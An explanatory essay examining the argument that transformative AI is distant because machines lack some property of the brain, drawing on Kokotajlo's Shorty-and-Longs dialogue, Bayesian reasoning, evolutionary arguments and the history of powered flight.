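# Arguments that transformative AI is far off because machines lack a necessary property of the brain

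## The argument and the two conditions it must meet

Many people who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon change the world on a large scale compare it with the human brain. Some argue that transformative AI is far off because machines need far more data than people do to learn. A toddler can learn to recognize cats after seeing only a few, while a machine may need a great many labelled photographs. Other doubters point instead to the brain's lifelong learning, its development in a body, or the fact that its cells do more than a diagram of their wiring would show. We can call the missing feature "property X", since the reasoning is the same whatever X is.

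In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a January 2021 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this class of arguments fails as people usually state it. He also described two further claims that would repair it.

### What counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Because that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, without human help, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time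 jobs in 2016, or that accounted for more than half of the world's wages that year, for about what it costs to employ people. Or it could drive the transition directly, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

Readers tend to picture something smaller. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser attributed this partly to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much more modest change. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution is far larger than any caused by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

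The comparison to the industrial revolution is still loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares several definitions, reasonably objects that even if AI outperformed people in many jobs or contributed heavily to science, it is far from obvious what would make the result comparable. Two people who disagree about whether property X is necessary may instead disagree about how much change counts as transformative.

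None of the definitions requires a copy of the human mind. An AI system may lack consciousness, emotions and many human abilities and still qualify under Karnofsky's definitions if it can change the world enough. He meant "transformative AI" to be less restrictive than "artificial general intelligence", a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a person can. His examples include systems that read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments, and systems that speed up a few important sciences while remaining limited elsewhere. An argument from property X must therefore show that an AI system needs X to do this kind of transformative work. Showing that the human mind depends on X is not enough, because it establishes only that a copy of the mind would need X.

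### Neural networks, training and timelines

The machines discussed here are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each connection has a weight (or parameter), a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A network's size is its number of weights. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the network an example, compares its output with the right answer, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It may repeat this millions of times with new examples, and in this way a network can learn to tell a dog from a cat without anyone writing rules for doing so.

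Training costs money because it uses computing power. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a lay summary of a long report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky attributed the cost to the size of the network and the kind of task. A larger network needs more computation for every example, and a million attempts at an hour-long task cost more than a million attempts at a one-second task. Developers can sometimes break a long task into short ones, as when a network learns to write an essay by learning to write a good next sentence.

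A forecast of AI timelines gives probabilities for when a stated milestone will be reached. Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train a network about ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks people do. According to Karnofsky, she estimated a more than 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Forecasters often quote only the median, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened.

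Forecasts have since moved much earlier. In a March essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), Scott Alexander judged that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. He put current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with later dates held mostly by people who expect the present approach to AI to prove fruitless. An argument from property X is one way to defend that expectation. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2026) all thought that AI able to replace a team of the world's best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring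 a substantial deliberate slowdown. Neither milestone is transformative AI, so the dates are not directly comparable with Cotra's. They do change what "far away" means, because even a prediction of 2035 seriously disagrees with a forecast of 2027, whereas arguing for delay in 2021 meant defending a wait of decades.

### Shorty and Longs

Kokotajlo wrote the dispute as a conversation between two invented speakers, Shorty and Longs. Shorty expects success soon after networks are large enough and have trained for long enough, and Longs does not. Kokotajlo ran the same conversation in parallel about birds and flying machines. Shorty begins by observing that human brains are giant neural networks. That is some reason to think that giant artificial ones could reach human-level AI, or at least AI with strategically important skills such as politics and science.

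Longs answers with a list of differences, which Kokotajlo took word for word from a friend who had read his draft. Artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which traces an error back through the network to find how much each weight contributed to it. The brain seems to do something closer to Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active together. A map of neurons and connection strengths may also be too coarse to capture what the brain computes, if chemical signals, processes inside the cell and the supporting glial cells matter. Brains also grow new neurons and reassign tissue after an injury, and artificial networks have no plausible counterpart to this.

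Shorty does not dispute the list but thinks size and training time are what matter. The largest network at the time was only a thousandth of the size of the human brain, but networks were growing fast. Shorty argues that human-level AI should be possible in principle once there is enough computing power to train a network as large as the brain for as long as a human lifetime, and that the remaining details should take no more than a few years to work out.

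Longs doubts that anybody knows what the key variables are. Brains seem to learn faster and from less data than machines, and we do not know why. Longs also objects to using the word "details" for something evolution took billions of generations to find. Engineers might have to repeat something like that search, training a whole population of brain-sized networks over many generations, which would take vastly more compute than training one. Even if they can do it much faster than evolution did, Longs thinks it presumptuous to assume that they will be fast enough for Shorty's threshold to be useful for forecasting.

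That threshold is the brain-and-lifetime milestone, the point at which developers can train a neural network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. It measures only computing power, so developers could pass it with a network that does nothing useful. Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague, which can shift the date a lot, and he allowed that the milestone might be further off than it seemed. One natural way to compare size is to match the network's weights with the brain's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, but Cotra added a factor of ten in case artificial networks make poorer use of their size. Training time is harder to measure. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, but it is unclear whether a second of seeing and hearing should count as one training example or as thousands.

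Both speakers can accept that the brain has features that machines lack. They disagree about how much of this "special sauce", as Kokotajlo called it, transformative AI needs in addition to size and training. Shorty thinks the amount is small enough for researchers to supply within a few years. An extreme sceptic would say that AI needs about as much as the brain contains. Longs, whose position is in between, thinks researchers will have to search as evolution did, have some brilliant new insights, or copy the brain.

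Kokotajlo considered this the biggest source of uncertainty about timelines. He quoted another writer, jylin04, who said that OpenAI favored training networks from a nearly blank start, while academics, especially those with a background in neuroscience or cognitive science, seemed to think that developers would have to build in a good deal of structure taken from the brain.

### The weak form and the strong form

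Longs's list of differences, offered as a reason for long timelines, is the weak form of the argument. Kokotajlo wrote out the pattern, which comes to this:

1. The brain has property X, and X seems important to how the brain functions.
2. Nobody knows how to make AI systems with property X.
3. Evolution took a long time to make brains with property X.
4. So there is reason to think that transformative AI is not near.

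Kokotajlo called this pattern "bogus". He rejected the last step because all three premises can be true while transformative AI is near. Transformative AI may not require X, or it may require X and researchers may find out how to supply it soon after they have the size and the training time. He gave three reasons to take the second possibility seriously: engineers can search for designs as evolution did, but much more efficiently; they can add still more size and training, which makes a working design easier to find; and they can use their own ingenuity and borrow ideas from biology.

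The strong form closes off both possibilities:

1. The brain has property X, and present AI systems lack it.
2. X is probably necessary for transformative AI. This is the first condition, necessity.
3. Researchers will probably not reproduce X soon after AI systems reach the required size and training. This is the second condition, delay.
4. So transformative AI will probably not arrive soon after AI systems reach that size and training.

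The argument needs both conditions. If X is necessary but easy to add once networks are large, the need for it hardly delays transformative AI. Even if X is decades away, transformative AI can arrive without it if a substitute (a different mechanism that does the same job for a machine) is available, much as aeroplanes arrived without flapping wings. A defender of the strong form who takes X to be data efficiency (how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill) has to argue both that a data-inefficient learner could not do the work that would make AI transformative and that a data-efficient one is a long way off. Kokotajlo sketched an argument of this kind and thought it was a good one, though it did not persuade him.

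The second condition depends on what "soon" means, and Kokotajlo's essay describes it in two ways. In the body of the essay, he wanted reasons to think that we will not figure X out "fairly quickly" after passing the key thresholds. In his conclusion, he set a stricter requirement, that X should stay out of reach even after developers have passed the brain-and-lifetime milestone by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The first wording describes a delay in years and the second a delay in computing power, and converting between them depends on how fast computing grows. Both delays are measured from the threshold, not from today, so showing that no present system has X does not address the second condition.

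Karnofsky arrived at nearly the same requirement while defending Cotra's forecast. The most common reason he heard for thinking the forecast was too early was that human brains reason in unique ways, which no AI will match without fundamentally new approaches. He granted that this might be correct. But a need for breakthroughs would make the forecast too early only if researchers couldn't achieve them in the coming decades. He found it hard to be confident that they couldn't, because even moderate progress draws money and talent into the field, and researchers would make a sustained attempt to fix a single weakness that was holding up progress.

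A few days after Kokotajlo's essay appeared, Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, summarized it in the weekly Alignment Newsletter. As Shah restated it, people argue that because evolution took a long time to make brains with property X, we should expect to take a long time too. This is not compelling, he wrote, because humans often solve problems differently from evolution and might never need X. A convincing version has to argue why X "really is necessary" and why it "won't follow quickly once everything else is in place". Shah generally agreed, and said this was part of why he liked Cotra's approach.

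The short version makes it easier to see that the argument assumes evolution's schedule is some guide to ours. But its last phrase is less exact than Kokotajlo's. Suppose AI lacks two necessary properties, and both will arrive ten years after its size and training are sufficient. Neither property lags behind "everything else", since the other is just as late, but transformative AI is still delayed by ten years. Kokotajlo avoids this problem by measuring the delay from when size and training are sufficient.

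### A later date, not an impossibility

If someone establishes both conditions for some property X, transformative AI will probably come later than a forecast from size and training alone would suggest. How much later depends on the evidence for the second condition, since "not soon" could mean five years or fifty. It does not follow that transformative AI will never come. That would require showing that no machine could ever have X and that no substitute could ever do its job, and a person can accept the strong form in full while believing neither.

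Transformative AI could still be far off even if such an argument fails. Kokotajlo said that he had rebutted some common objections to Shorty and offered only weak evidence in Shorty's favour. Forecasts based on size and training can also be too early for reasons that have little to do with the brain. As Karnofsky pointed out, developers must hire researchers and run experiments. They must also find a way to give an AI system a huge number of tries at work like original science, which may be prohibitively difficult however much computing power they can buy.

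## Why a list of unexplained brain features is weak evidence

Kokotajlo's case against the weak form allows that brains may differ from machines in every way Longs lists. He still counts the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency as "almost zero evidence" that transformative AI will be difficult to build. He imagines that it is easy, and that developers need only a simple network ten times the size of his own brain. In that world, he wrote, "my brain would still look the way it does". If he is right, we can learn little about whether transformative AI is easy to build by looking at the brain.

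### Putting a number on it

The likelihood of a piece of evidence under a hypothesis is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Dividing the likelihood under one hypothesis by the likelihood under another gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the first over the second. A ratio of 1 favours neither. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, uses this ratio to turn the odds before seeing the evidence into the odds afterwards:

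odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if "near" ÷ probability of the evidence if "far")

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that transformative AI is near and a 70% chance that it is far, so the odds on "near" are 30 to 70, or about 0.429. They then learn that the brain has many important features that nobody can explain or reproduce. This was certain to be true if transformative AI is far (probability 1) and almost certain if it is near (0.99), since there is a small chance that science would have explained these features by now. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, 0.99, gives new odds of about 0.424, so the whole list lowers the probability of "near" from 30% to about 29.8%.

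The result depends heavily on the 0.99, the probability that the brain would still have many unexplained features if transformative AI were near. Using 0.8 instead would give 25.5%, and 0.5 would give 17.6%. But 0.5 would mean an even chance that few unexplained features would be left in that case, which is hard to believe when biologists cannot fully explain nervous systems of a few dozen cells.

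A longer list adds little evidence. Twenty independent items, each with a ratio of 0.99, would lower the 30% to 26%. But the items on a list like Longs's are not independent. Anyone who knows that the brain evolved already expects many of them, so each new item adds less than the one before.

Differences between brains and artificial neural networks are also easy to find. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces artificial neural networks back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each brain cell as a logic device that either turns on or doesn't. Any feature of a living cell that this description leaves out can be added to a list of differences.

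Some people who draw up such lists notice this problem themselves. *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, an essay from the software research company Galois, presents its issues as a small sample of those that machine-learning researchers have mostly not addressed. It suggests that pessimists may cite them as evidence that artificial general intelligence "may be a long time coming". It then concedes that all of this might be moot, because such a system could come from networks that look very little like a brain.

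### Why evolution would produce such a brain anyway

Kokotajlo gave five reasons to expect a brain like ours even if a much simpler network with ten times as many neurons could do everything our brain does.

Evolution tends to produce designs that are hard to understand, whether or not the task requires them to be. Kokotajlo's example was bird flight, which still held basic mysteries when people were about to build aeroplanes. An example with far fewer parts is a circuit of just 37 logic gates, which Adrian Thompson designed in 1996 using an evolutionary process. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, described it in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. The circuit did something that seems impossible with so few components. It ran differently on nominally identical chips, it did not use all its transistors as on/off switches, and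 its parts influenced one another through stray electromagnetic or power-line effects. A conventional circuit for the same task would presumably need more gates, but an engineer could understand it from its diagram.

A brain ten times larger would also use ten times the energy, make an animal less mobile and have trouble fitting through the birth canal. Evolution therefore favours clever modules and instincts that provide the same abilities with a smaller brain. AI developers face much looser limits. Byrnes estimated that a computer could be about 10,000 times less energy-efficient than a brain before its electricity cost as much as his local minimum wage. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so that computer would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

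Animals collect much of their training data in childhood, and long childhoods are dangerous. An animal that needed ten times as much experience would have far more chances to die before it could reproduce, so it is better off being born with some behaviour already in place. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) make the related point in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that the deadlier the environment, the less time an animal has to benefit from extra learning ability. Animals would therefore have faced strong selection to learn from little data whether or not a learner with plenty of data could reach the same level.

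Evolution's search also takes almost no extra resources, because millions of individuals live and die over millions of generations anyway, and each tests a slightly different design. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that all living animals together have about 10^25 neurons. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in a one-year computer run would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time of their estimate managed 10^16. With so much searching, intricate refinements will accumulate even where they bring only a small advantage.

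If transformative AI did need those refinements, and simulating evolution were the only way to find them, Longs would be right to expect a very long wait. Shulman and Bostrom thought that engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the arms race between parasites and immune systems. But they didn't know whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they doubted that the reduction would be enough.

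Kokotajlo's last reason is that most of the brain's complexity may be there to make the animal want the right things. A brain that started out blank might be extremely capable and still leave no descendants, because nothing would direct its abilities towards survival and reproduction. Byrnes's account gives this some support. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, he assigned more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex and the cerebellum, to a "Learning Subsystem" that starts out knowing nothing and learns within a lifetime. The rest, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds the innate drives and reflexes that steer the learning. If Byrnes is right, much of what evolution built into the brain is a system of rewards, and developers can write a different one.

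His division is controversial. Byrnes himself says in *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* that most evolutionary psychologists would reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Machinery for motivation may also contribute to ability. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone recalled proposing in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions (measures of error that a learner tries to reduce). Different cost functions might train different parts of the cortex, so that an animal learns exactly what its way of life requires. If so, the drives partly explain why people learn so well from so little data, and a developer who left them out might lose some of that ability.

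Kokotajlo's five reasons apply best to features that save energy, room in the skull or years of childhood. Animals are short of those things, but a developer with a data centre can often do without such features. The reasons do not rule out a feature that provides an ability which no amount of size and training would supply. They explain why the list would be long in either case, which makes it weak evidence. But they are not evidence that transformative AI is near, so the person who began at 30% has no reason to go higher.

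### When the evidence is more specific

The 0.99 also depends on the list's author having chosen each feature because brains have it and machines don't. That difference is a poor guide to what transformative AI needs, even if every feature is important to the brain. The calculation changes if someone singles out a feature because machines without it keep failing in the way one would expect from its absence.

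Suppose that AI systems lack X and that, as they improve at almost everything else, they repeatedly fail at one kind of task, such as carrying a project through several months without help. If transformative AI is far off because X is missing, this pattern is very likely, say 0.9. If transformative AI is near, the pattern is less likely, say 0.3, but still possible, because a weakness can persist until shortly before somebody fixes it. The likelihood ratio is now one third, so odds of 30 to 70 become 10 to 70. The probability of "near" falls from 30% to 12.5%, a far larger change than the whole list of twenty features produces.

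It could also count against the sceptic. On the same numbers, the probability that systems lacking X would not show the pattern is 0.7 if transformative AI is near and 0.1 if it is far. That result would be seven times as likely if transformative AI is near, so observing it would raise the probability of "near" from 30% to 75%. Anyone who would treat the failures as strong evidence for delay has to accept that their absence would be strong evidence against it.

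If a second developer's system failed for unrelated reasons, the ratio would apply again and the probability would drop to about 4.5%. But when two companies train similar networks on similar data, the second failure is predictable from the first and adds little evidence.

In January 2026, Byrnes asked whether a language model could write a business plan, found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human intervention. He judged that the models at the time fell "wildly, comically short". His example is much better evidence than a remark about glial cells, because it concerns work that could plausibly change an economy. But it doesn't show which missing property causes the failure, or that any single property does. It also covers only the systems available that month, so its weight depends on whether later systems keep failing.

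### Human intelligence evolved only once

Another reply is that human-like intelligence evolved only once, while flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Perhaps, then, at least one of the brain's special features was hard to evolve, and engineers should expect to find it hard to build too.

Shulman and Bostrom explain why the evolution of intelligence on Earth does not prove that intelligence is easy to produce. Only intelligent beings can ask how often intelligence evolves, so their own planet is not a fair sample. This is an observation selection effect. Even if intelligence arose on only one living planet in 10^1000, every civilization would still find that it had evolved on its own planet. This is a problem for the argument, made by optimists such as Hans Moravec and David Chalmers, that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, engineers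 should manage it before long.

The same kind of reasoning weakens the pessimists' case. Humans became the dominant tool-users and caused mass extinctions, which, as Shulman and Bostrom note, included all the other hominids. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents others from following, most civilizations will find themselves without equals whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. In either case, we should expect to see that such intelligence evolved only once, so that observation, like the list, has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

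How much further one can go depends on an unsettled philosophical question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. On heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms on heads but only 1% are on tails, so heads is a hundred times as likely as tails. If you also accept the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The two effects cancel, and heads and tails are equally likely.

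The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, because there would then be many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom admit that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the existence of humans doesn't settle how hard intelligence is to evolve, so we need evidence that the selection effect does not distort.

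Traits that evolved outside the human line can help show how much luck evolution needed to produce intelligence, because we could have existed without them. Octopuses developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use, although their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. The line leading to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. These cases count against the idea that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to complex learning. But the animals may use methods that would not scale up to human intelligence, and the luck may have been needed earlier, to produce the nervous systems they all inherited.

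The timing of human evolution also suggests that it included few very improbable steps. The physicist Brandon Carter suggested that it included "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Robin Hanson compared this to picking a series of locks within an hour. Among people who succeed, the hard locks will all have taken about the same time, and about that much time will be left at the end. Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left, so the model allows for only a few hard steps. Hanson calculated that with seven of them, just 21% of the planets that produce intelligence would have done so as early as ours. Under the model, it is also very likely that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

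Carter used this reasoning to argue that intelligent life is rare, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that the model is evidence against intelligence evolving very easily. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges the model's main assumptions using the history of Earth's surface environment. It argues that beings like us were more likely to evolve than the model implies, but does not claim that our species was inevitable.

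A more practical weakness of the reply is that it supports the argument from property X only if X is the thing that evolved just once. Learning, memory and tool use all appear in animals far from the human line, so the reply gives little support to anyone who takes X to be a general ability to learn. Language is a better candidate, but machines already use it fluently. Byrnes objects that language models learned language from their training data and could not have invented it, as people did. That would make X the ability to develop such things from nothing, which is a narrower and more interesting claim than the one about rarity.

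### Understanding the brain and building something like it

Even if neuroscientists need a century to understand the brain, engineers may be able to borrow its methods sooner. Byrnes's essay treats these as separate jobs. He doubts that anybody will explain everything the brain does, neuron by neuron, in the foreseeable future. He quotes a history of neuroscience on a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls a lobster's stomach. Researchers have its complete wiring diagram and have studied it for decades, yet they still cannot fully explain how it works. (Byrnes had not checked the underlying studies.) But the cluster's output is a simple rhythm, which a programmer can produce with a single line of code.

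Byrnes generalizes from this, arguing that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary software that does the same. He applies the idea to glial cells, which are on Longs's list. He thinks removing them would probably break many of the brain's computations, because evolution uses whatever is available. But if they had never existed, he expects that evolution would have produced a circuit with the same function and much the same design. He adds that he knows almost nothing about glial cells and is speculating.

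His most surprising claim is that the main principles of human intelligence will be easier to understand than the nervous system of a microscopic worm with a hundred neurons. Any detail of the worm might be an accident, or might help it in a situation that comes up once in five generations, and researchers have no good way to tell which. When they study human intelligence, they have a definite target, such as explaining how people hold a conversation or invent a technology. He is most confident about the neocortex, the large and fairly uniform outer part of the brain, and much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus. An instinct there might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499, so it may have no simple explanation.

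The 2022 post *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* compares knowing enough to build a brain-like AI with knowing how to train an image-recognition network. Many people can train one but can't explain what the individual weights in the trained network are for.

But the lobster example may make the job look easier than it is, because programmers already knew how to produce a rhythm. "Learn a new skill from a handful of examples" is just as easy to state, but that does not make it easy to code. Byrnes argues well that ignorance about neurons need not delay engineers. He gives less support for how long it takes to find an algorithm once its purpose is clear, and he called his own early estimate of perhaps a few decades a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

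His current view shows that someone can think AI lacks something important that the brain has without expecting a long delay. He believes that the brain runs a kind of learning algorithm that nobody has invented yet and that today's language models lack abilities it provides, so he is closer to Longs than to Shorty on what is missing. But in January 2026 he still expected superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years, while allowing that it might take more or less time.

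## Powered flight as a precedent

In the late-1800s version of the conversation, Shorty applies the same reasoning to flying machines as to AI. Shorty argues that birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so people should be able to build winged machines that do the same once motors match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Longs answers that nobody knows how birds soar or steer. Shorty was right about flight, and Kokotajlo offers this as weak evidence that Shorty may be right about AI too.

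### Engines and bird muscle

Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable before he had any data. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the motor of the Wright Flyer, which made the first controlled, powered aeroplane flights in 1903, and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect the power and weight of other engines, mainly from before 1910. On the resulting graph, the engines' ratios improve over time, and aeroplanes appear at about the point where engines catch up with birds.

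The Wrights' own engines show how quickly the power-to-weight ratio was rising. *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (Hobbs, 1971), a Smithsonian study, gives the ranges below. The last column converts them to watts per kilogram.

| Engine | Horsepower | Weight (lb) | Watts per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flights, 1903 | 12 | 140–180 | 110–140 |
| Experimental flights, 1904–1905 | 15–21 | 160–170 | 145–215 |
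| Demonstrations and service, 1908–1911 | 28–42 | 160–180 | 255–430 |

The weights are uncertain because the records don't always include accessories. Bird flight muscle produces from roughly 100 watts per kilogram in steady flight to nearly 400 in a quail taking off, so the 1903 engine was near the bottom of that range.

Kokotajlo's data have gaps. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines, though Kokotajlo thinks somebody would have mentioned an exceptionally good one. For most of the steam engines, they had only the weight of the whole locomotive. Kokotajlo guesses that the engine made up half of it, which would double their power-to-weight ratios, but the two best steam engines need no correction. The figure for birds comes from a single species. He says the graph would look basically the same if the average bird's muscle were twice or half as powerful. The table supports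 him in the case of twice the power, since the Wrights more than doubled their engines' ratio within about eight years, so engines would have matched birds only a few years later.

Physics explains why the ratio matters. An aircraft in level flight needs

power = weight × speed ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio × propeller efficiency)

where the lift-to-drag ratio is the upward force on the aircraft divided by the air resistance. Suppose that the Flyer and its pilot weighed 3,300 newtons (a mass of about 340 kg) and moved through the air at 13 metres per second, with a lift-to-drag ratio of 6 and propellers that were 75% efficient. The formula then gives about 9,500 watts, or 13 horsepower, which is close to the 12 that Orville Wright calculated for the first flight. A heavier engine raises the weight in the formula, so if its power-to-weight ratio is too low, making it bigger does not help.

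Bird muscle does not appear in the formula, however, and a better lift-to-drag ratio lowers the power needed. In 1979 a cyclist pedalled an aircraft, the *Gossamer Albatross*, across the English Channel, although Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle at its best has only about a tenth of the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Flight therefore never physically required matching birds' power-to-weight ratio, but that ratio was a good guide to what designers needed around 1903, with the materials and aerodynamics they had.

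### What aeroplanes did without

Flapping proved unnecessary for powered flight, because propellers and fixed wings provide the thrust and lift that birds get from it. Kokotajlo found that a full aerodynamic theory of flapping was still missing more than a century after the Wrights, but this gap has not held up aviation. Some engineers still like the idea of flapping aircraft, and John Lienhard of the University of Houston expects people to fly one day in aeroplanes that flap their wings like hawks or hummingbirds.

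Powered flight also did not require soaring, which people learned to do soon afterwards. Nineteenth-century observers could not explain how buzzards crossed the sky without moving their wings, since few realized that air moves up and down as well as sideways. In 1911, eight years after the first powered flight, Orville Wright kept a glider in the air for almost ten minutes.

Birds can take off from almost anywhere, while the Wright Flyer needed a launching rail. Aeroplanes soon had wheels and could take off from a level field, but heavy ones still need a runway. Helicopters, which don't need one, did not enter mass production until the 1940s. Aviation developed without this ability because people could build airfields. People can compensate for an ability a machine lacks by changing its surroundings as well as by adding a part to it.

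Energy efficiency is the property most like those that people cite about the brain, and there are figures for it. AI Impacts (2020), a project that looks for historical evidence about the future of AI, compared two animals with ten machines. One of its measures is how far a flyer carries each kilogram of its weight on a joule of energy. The other ignores weight and asks only how far it flies on a kilojoule. These are some of the average scores:

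| Flyer | Kilogram-metres per joule | Metres per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

The Wright Flyer needed about 50 times as much energy as an albatross to move a kilogram the same distance. The 747-400, which entered service in 1989, still needs three to four times as much. Aviation developed without first matching the albatross's efficiency.

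The score of the Zephyr, a solar-powered drone that AI Impacts added in 2022, leaves out the sunlight that must supply most of its energy, which is why engineers appear to be far ahead. If the counted energy were all the drone used, its air resistance would be about a thousandth of its weight, and even the best gliders only get down to about a seventieth. Albatrosses and butterflies also get uncounted help from the wind, so none of these figures measures design alone. *Flights of wonder* summed up the project's finished comparison, before the Zephyr was included, as "Evolution mostly won." That was true of efficiency, but it made little difference to whether aeroplanes changed the world.

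### Flight control

An aeroplane that nobody can control will crash, so control meets the first condition. It also meets the second if it took a long time to develop once engines were good enough.

The Wrights thought that control was the basic problem of flight and, according to Hobbs, treated the engine as secondary. Hackaday's *The Wright Flyer* (2017) describes other designers who steered with a vertical rudder as if they were in a boat, and some who tried to make the aircraft stable by itself because they thought no pilot could react to gusts in time. The Wrights wanted the pilot to have full control. They saw that birds turn by changing the angle of their wingtips, and they built gliders with wings that the pilot could twist. When the gliders produced less lift than they expected from published tables, they built a wind tunnel in 1901 and measured about 200 small model wings. They started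 on their engine only shortly before Christmas 1902 and had it running about two months later.

Good engines existed before anyone could use them to fly. Wilbur Wright said in a September 1901 lecture, quoted by Hobbs, that several builders had already made motors weighing nine pounds per horsepower. That is about 180 watts per kilogram, better than the engine the brothers flew with two years later. Their rival Samuel Langley had an engine that produced four times as much power as the Wrights' at about the same weight, according to the historian Tom Crouch in Invention & Technology's *Letters to the Editor* (1986). Langley's aeroplane never flew, and its last attempt ended in the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights succeeded. Crouch credits the brothers with spending years on a design that needed so little power that they could use a crude engine based on ten-year-old technology.

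Hiram Maxim, who invented the automatic machine gun, got off the ground even earlier. Ingenium's *Sorry, but no, the Wright brothers did not really invent the airplane* describes the enormous steam-powered aeroplane he tested in England in 1894, after trying parts for it in a wind tunnel. It produced enough lift to break the guard rails meant to hold it down, but Maxim had no adequate way to control it in free flight.

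Kokotajlo knew the story that insight and experiment explained the Wrights' success, but replied that these determined who invented the aeroplane, not in which decade. Alberto Santos-Dumont's flight in France supports him. In November 1906 Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres in a clumsy aircraft with an engine of about 50 horsepower, so someone would probably have flown within a few years even without the Wrights. However, the French already knew something of the Wrights' work, because news of their gliders had reached Paris in 1903.

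How much this helps Shorty depends on how precise the forecast has to be. If Maxim's engines were good enough, the problem of control delayed flight by nine years. That would hardly have mattered to someone in 1850 guessing the century in which people would fly. But rival forecasts for transformative AI are now often only a few years apart, so a delay as long as Maxim's would prove many of today's sceptics right.

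The Wrights also worked out control on gliders, so stronger engines did not make that part of the problem easier for them. In principle, somebody could have solved it decades earlier. Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides in Germany, steering by shifting his weight, before a crash killed him in 1896. The prospect of a usable engine may have drawn more talented people to the problem in the 1890s, which would explain why control and engines arrived so close together, but we can't tell from a graph of engines whether this happened.

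Kokotajlo suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued plausibly, from either energy efficiency or flight control, that powered flight was far off. Both arguments would have been wrong, because efficiency was "insufficiently necessary" and control "insufficiently difficult". His judgment about efficiency is sound. His judgment about control is correct if a few years counts as soon, and it depends on the Wrights having approached the problem unusually well.

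### A flying machine that would not have flown

Kokotajlo also misjudged the problem of control. To show that a very powerful engine would allow a very simple design, he imagined motors with 100 times the power for their weight. He wrote that they could fly a U-shaped craft with a low centre of gravity, a helicopter-style rotor on each tip and a small propeller for steering. A reader replied that the low centre of gravity would not keep the craft upright.

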